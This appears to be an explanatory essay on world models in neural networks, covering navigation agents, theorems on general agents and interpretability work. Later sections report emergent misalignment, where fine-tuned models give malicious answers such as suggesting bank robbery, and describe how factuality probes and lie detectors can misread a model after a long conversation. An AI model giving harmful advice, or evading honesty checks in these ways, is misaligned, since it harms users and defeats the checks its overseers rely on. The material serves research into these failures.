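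The network's only memory of the house is a list of numbers that it passes from each step to the next. The list starts empty on every attempt, so this memory consists of activations, while any general skill at getting around houses is in the weights. Agents that could remember only one step almost never reached their goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or some 89 metres of travel, so the agents use information from much earlier in the journey.

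To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from it. They measured the overlap with the true plan as the area the two plans share divided by the area that either covers. The overlap averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained network that they led along the same path. When an agent had travelled close to one wall, the drawing often included a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The researchers accept that what the drawing network had learned about how houses are usually laid out contributed to such guesses.

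The researchers also gave one agent's memory to another. They modelled this test on a 1973 experiment in which a human carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food. In the computer version, a second agent of the same design, trained to use such memories, started where the first had started, with a copy of the first agent's final memory. Its efficiency was 85.0%, and it left out the loops the first agent had made. It did equally well going back from the goal to the start, which would be hard to do from a stored list of turns.

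The first agent's memory accounts for only part of this improvement. When the second agent started with an empty memory, its efficiency was about 72%, which was 13 points lower than with the first agent's memory but still about 9 points higher than the first agent's efficiency. The 13-point difference shows that the memory contains information about the house that another network can learn to use. But the second agent, like a probe, was trained to read that information, so its success doesn't show that the first agent used its memory in the same way.

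The agents' memory also leaves things out. Networks trained to work out an agent's earlier positions from its memory made larger errors for stretches where the agent had gone round in a loop. The memory seems to keep mostly what helps the agent reach its current goal, whereas a surveyor's map would also include the dead ends. A pragmatist could accept a map that is selective in this way.

Acting doesn't always produce even this much of a map. An agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, learned the shortest routes there and always succeeded, but it never succeeded in a new house. There was no convincing evidence that maps could be decoded from agents with depth cameras, although a sighted agent in earlier work was more efficient than the blind ones. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps develop only when the task has no easier solution. If so, whether a network can succeed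 without a map matters more than whether it learns by acting or by predicting.

### What an agent's choices reveal

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an inner model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict this for any agent with sufficiently general skills. It rests on these assumptions:

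- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in and can get from any state to any other.
- There are at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n steps in a fixed order, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer alternatives joined by "or". The agent's choices involve no randomness.
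- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has probability P = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals of 51 steps is guaranteed to have an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.9) needs goals of 501 steps for the same guarantee. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps may have an error of 0.02, which is twice P, so it needn't have learned much about that event.

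In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with a probability of 0.3, which the observer doesn't know. The agent can turleft and succeed if the door opens at most r times in ten pulls, or turn right and succeed if it opens more than r times. With r = 2, the left alternative has a 38% chance of success and the right one 62%, so a perfect agent turns right. With r = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it turns left. From this switch, the observer can calculate that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, without touching the lever. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

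Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning it is perfect only at goals concerning the very next state, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. To open the door at once, it needs to know whether the lever or a button works more often, but not how often either works. This exception would cover simple habits that tie a cue directly to an act.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the method still worked well because the agents were competent on average.

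### A map that the traveller never consults

The theorem leaves open whether an agent has a map that it can use itself. Take the traveller who memorised a table of next towns for the ring road. Whenever his next town is also his destination, a road must join it to the town he is in. An observer could therefore ask him about every pair of towns and draw a perfect map from his answers. His choices contain the map in the sense that someone else can recover it, but he has no map to consult, or to correct when a road closes. In Dennett's terms, his knowledge of the roads is tacit.

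Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning. In their title, they write that agents "contain" world models, which is easy to read as a stronger claim.

A table large enough for the proof would fit on any computer. The proof needs only n goals for each transition, and the experiment's environment has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions, so goals of 50 steps would require 100,000 first choices. The agent would also need to know how to get back to the lever, but this takes only a fixed move for each state. A defender of the picture account can object that the number of possible goals grows enormously with n, so a table covering them all would be impossibly large. This is a good point about an agent that can achieve all of them, but the proof doesn't require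 so many. A larger environment would favour something more compact than a table, though it could still be a collection of local rules like those in Othello-GPT.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't always tell where they are. One version of his result needs only goals with two alternatives. His proof also makes it clearer that the model an observer recovers needn't guide anything except the agent's first, revealing choice. After that, the agent can wander at random, because with no time limit it will eventually reach the lever often enough. It might even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if agents had to be quick. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn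 Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a similar result for agents with limited observation by assuming that the environment can start again from the beginning.

Lu, Wu and colleagues doubt that real agents meet the assumption about competence. In *World Models in Pieces* (2026), they proved that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its present state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum length, but it undermines the hope of getting an ever more accurate model from ever longer goals. Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of 50 steps, their method guarantees an error of at most about 0.04, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem. But their procedure needs the true probability to certify a transition,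 so researchers can use it to confirm what an agent has learned about a known environment, but not to learn about an unknown one.

The theorem and its extensions all concern a finished policy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, describes a spectrum from look-up tables that stay the same after training to agents that model their environment and adapt. Researchers can distinguish the two only when something changes, and a correction is the most informative change.

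### From insecure code to bank robbery

Language models often can't recall a fact from training in reverse, but some training affects their behavior much more widely than anyone intended. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

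In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. They asked a model fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, and its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not produce the effect. Reinforcement learning did, although the models received only a score for each answer and had no examples to copy. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

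Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misconduct. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

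Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A villain or a sarcastic adviser is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about cars, so making such a character more active raises the probability of the bad answers in the training data and lowers the training error. It also makes the model more likely to give bad advice about other subjects, such as money.

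In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for texts connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

### One variable or many adjustments

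A habit theorist can describe emergent misalignment as a general disposition to give harmful help. On this view, training strengthened the disposition in one kind of case, which made it stronger in others too. The rival view is that the model has a shared internal variable for the kind of character it is playing, and many later processes depend on that variable, as many moves depend on the taxi's position.

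Suppose the model's tendency to misbehave in area d is

T_d = b_d + c_d · z + h_d,

where b_d is its original tendency, z is the strength of the harmful character, c_d is how much that character affects area d, and h_d is a change that affects only this area. Let c be 1 for code and 0.8 for advice about money. If fine-tuning on insecure code raises z by 2 and h for code by 1, the tendency rises by 3 for code and by 1.6 for money. If researchers then fine-tune the model on good health advice and this lowers z by 2, the tendency for money returns to normal, while the one for code stays 1 too high.

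Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again for only 35 small steps. Fine-tuning on correct code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning on good health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But after longer retraining, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. The simple model explains this well, but so does a general habit, because practice at giving good health advice might weaken bad habits about money more than bad habits about code.

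The two descriptions predict different patterns of side effects. With a single shared variable, the side effects should keep the same proportions whatever bad material the researchers use, because the proportions depend only on the values of c. If a habit spreads by similarity instead, the side effects should be worst in the areas the model treats as most like its training examples. Wang and colleagues found that the type of misconduct depended on the data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. This counts against a single variable, although the researchers produced the code examples differently from the advice.

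Several variables could explain the differences. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. No single feature produced the same mixture of misconduct as any fine-tuned model. But ten adjustable features can fit almost any mixture after the fact. A stricter test would measure what each feature does in the original model and how much fine-tuning increases its activity, then predict the mixture before anyone looks at the answers. There is slight evidence that this might work, since models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and also gave more absurd answers.

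Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence for both views. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in fairly similar ways, as we would expect if it had changed a shared variable. But the model misbehaved more on some prompts than on others, and the activations for a prompt before fine-tuning could predict how badly the model would respond to it afterwards. A habit theorist would expect this if the damage spreads to prompts the model already treats as similar to the training prompts.

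The features may cause the misconduct or may be by-products of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this question by identifying a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random sets of the same size. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes to test this by combining harmful fine-tuning with a second objective that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still turned harmful while the other roles stayed distinct, the loss of that ability could not be the cause.

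The most direct test would be to hold the persona features at their original values throughout fine-tuning. If the model then learned to write insecure code but stayed harmless otherwise, the broad misconduct would depend on these features. If the misconduct appeared anyway, it would have to come from changes elsewhere in the weights. The results of subtracting the toxic persona direction make the first outcome more likely, at least for this kind of misconduct. Even then, the features would explain only which character the model plays. The weights would still contain what a villain would say about money, health or politics, as a large set of habits that the features switch on.

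### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Corrections can also change a model's answers within one conversation, while its weights stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied what happens to the activations. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and recorded the activations of Gemma 3, a Google model, as it processed each possible answer. A linear probe then found a direction that separated factual answers from false ones. They summarised its success as

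margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer),

adding up over all the questions. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question contributes 3. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, it contributes −2, and the direction now labels the false answer as the more factual one.

A three-turn exchange about "opposite day", in which the model was supposed to give wrong answers, was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might have learned to detect the answer the situation called for. So Lampinen and colleagues trained new probes on questions from both normal and opposite-day conversations, to find a direction that tracked the facts in both.

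The new direction also reversed when the researchers replayed two conversations, one in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness and one in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin for questions about the topic was negative, while the margin for general science questions had hardly changed. The model's answers followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general questions. The chakra case is clearer than the consciousness case because people disagree about which answers about consciousness are factual.

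The direction reversed even though Gemma hadn't written the claims in either conversation. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin partly recovered but stayed negative. The reversals were strongest in the largest Gemma model and nearly absent in the smallest.

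Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and hasn't changed its beliefs. If so, the direction might keep a fixed meaning, something like "true according to the current speaker". Researchers likewise found the Othello network's board easy to read once they looked for "mine" and "yours". The debate script supports this idea. So do the general questions, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

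Their steering experiment is harder to reconcile with a fixed meaning. They found another direction, this one in the activations just before the answer. Adding it at the start of a conversation made the model more likely to say yes, but adding it after the chakra conversation made the model more likely to say no. If the meaning of an internal state depends on how later layers respond to it, the meaning of this one had changed. In the conversation about consciousness, however, the effect hardly changed. The two experiments also used different positions in the text, so the steering result doesn't show what the factuality direction does.

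Labels from a sparse autoencoder have the same problem, because researchers usually assume that an entry means the same thing throughout a text. The risk is greatest for lie detectors built on a factuality direction. A detector could pass every test on single questions and then, after a long conversation about chakras, classify the model's false claims as honest and its true ones as lies.
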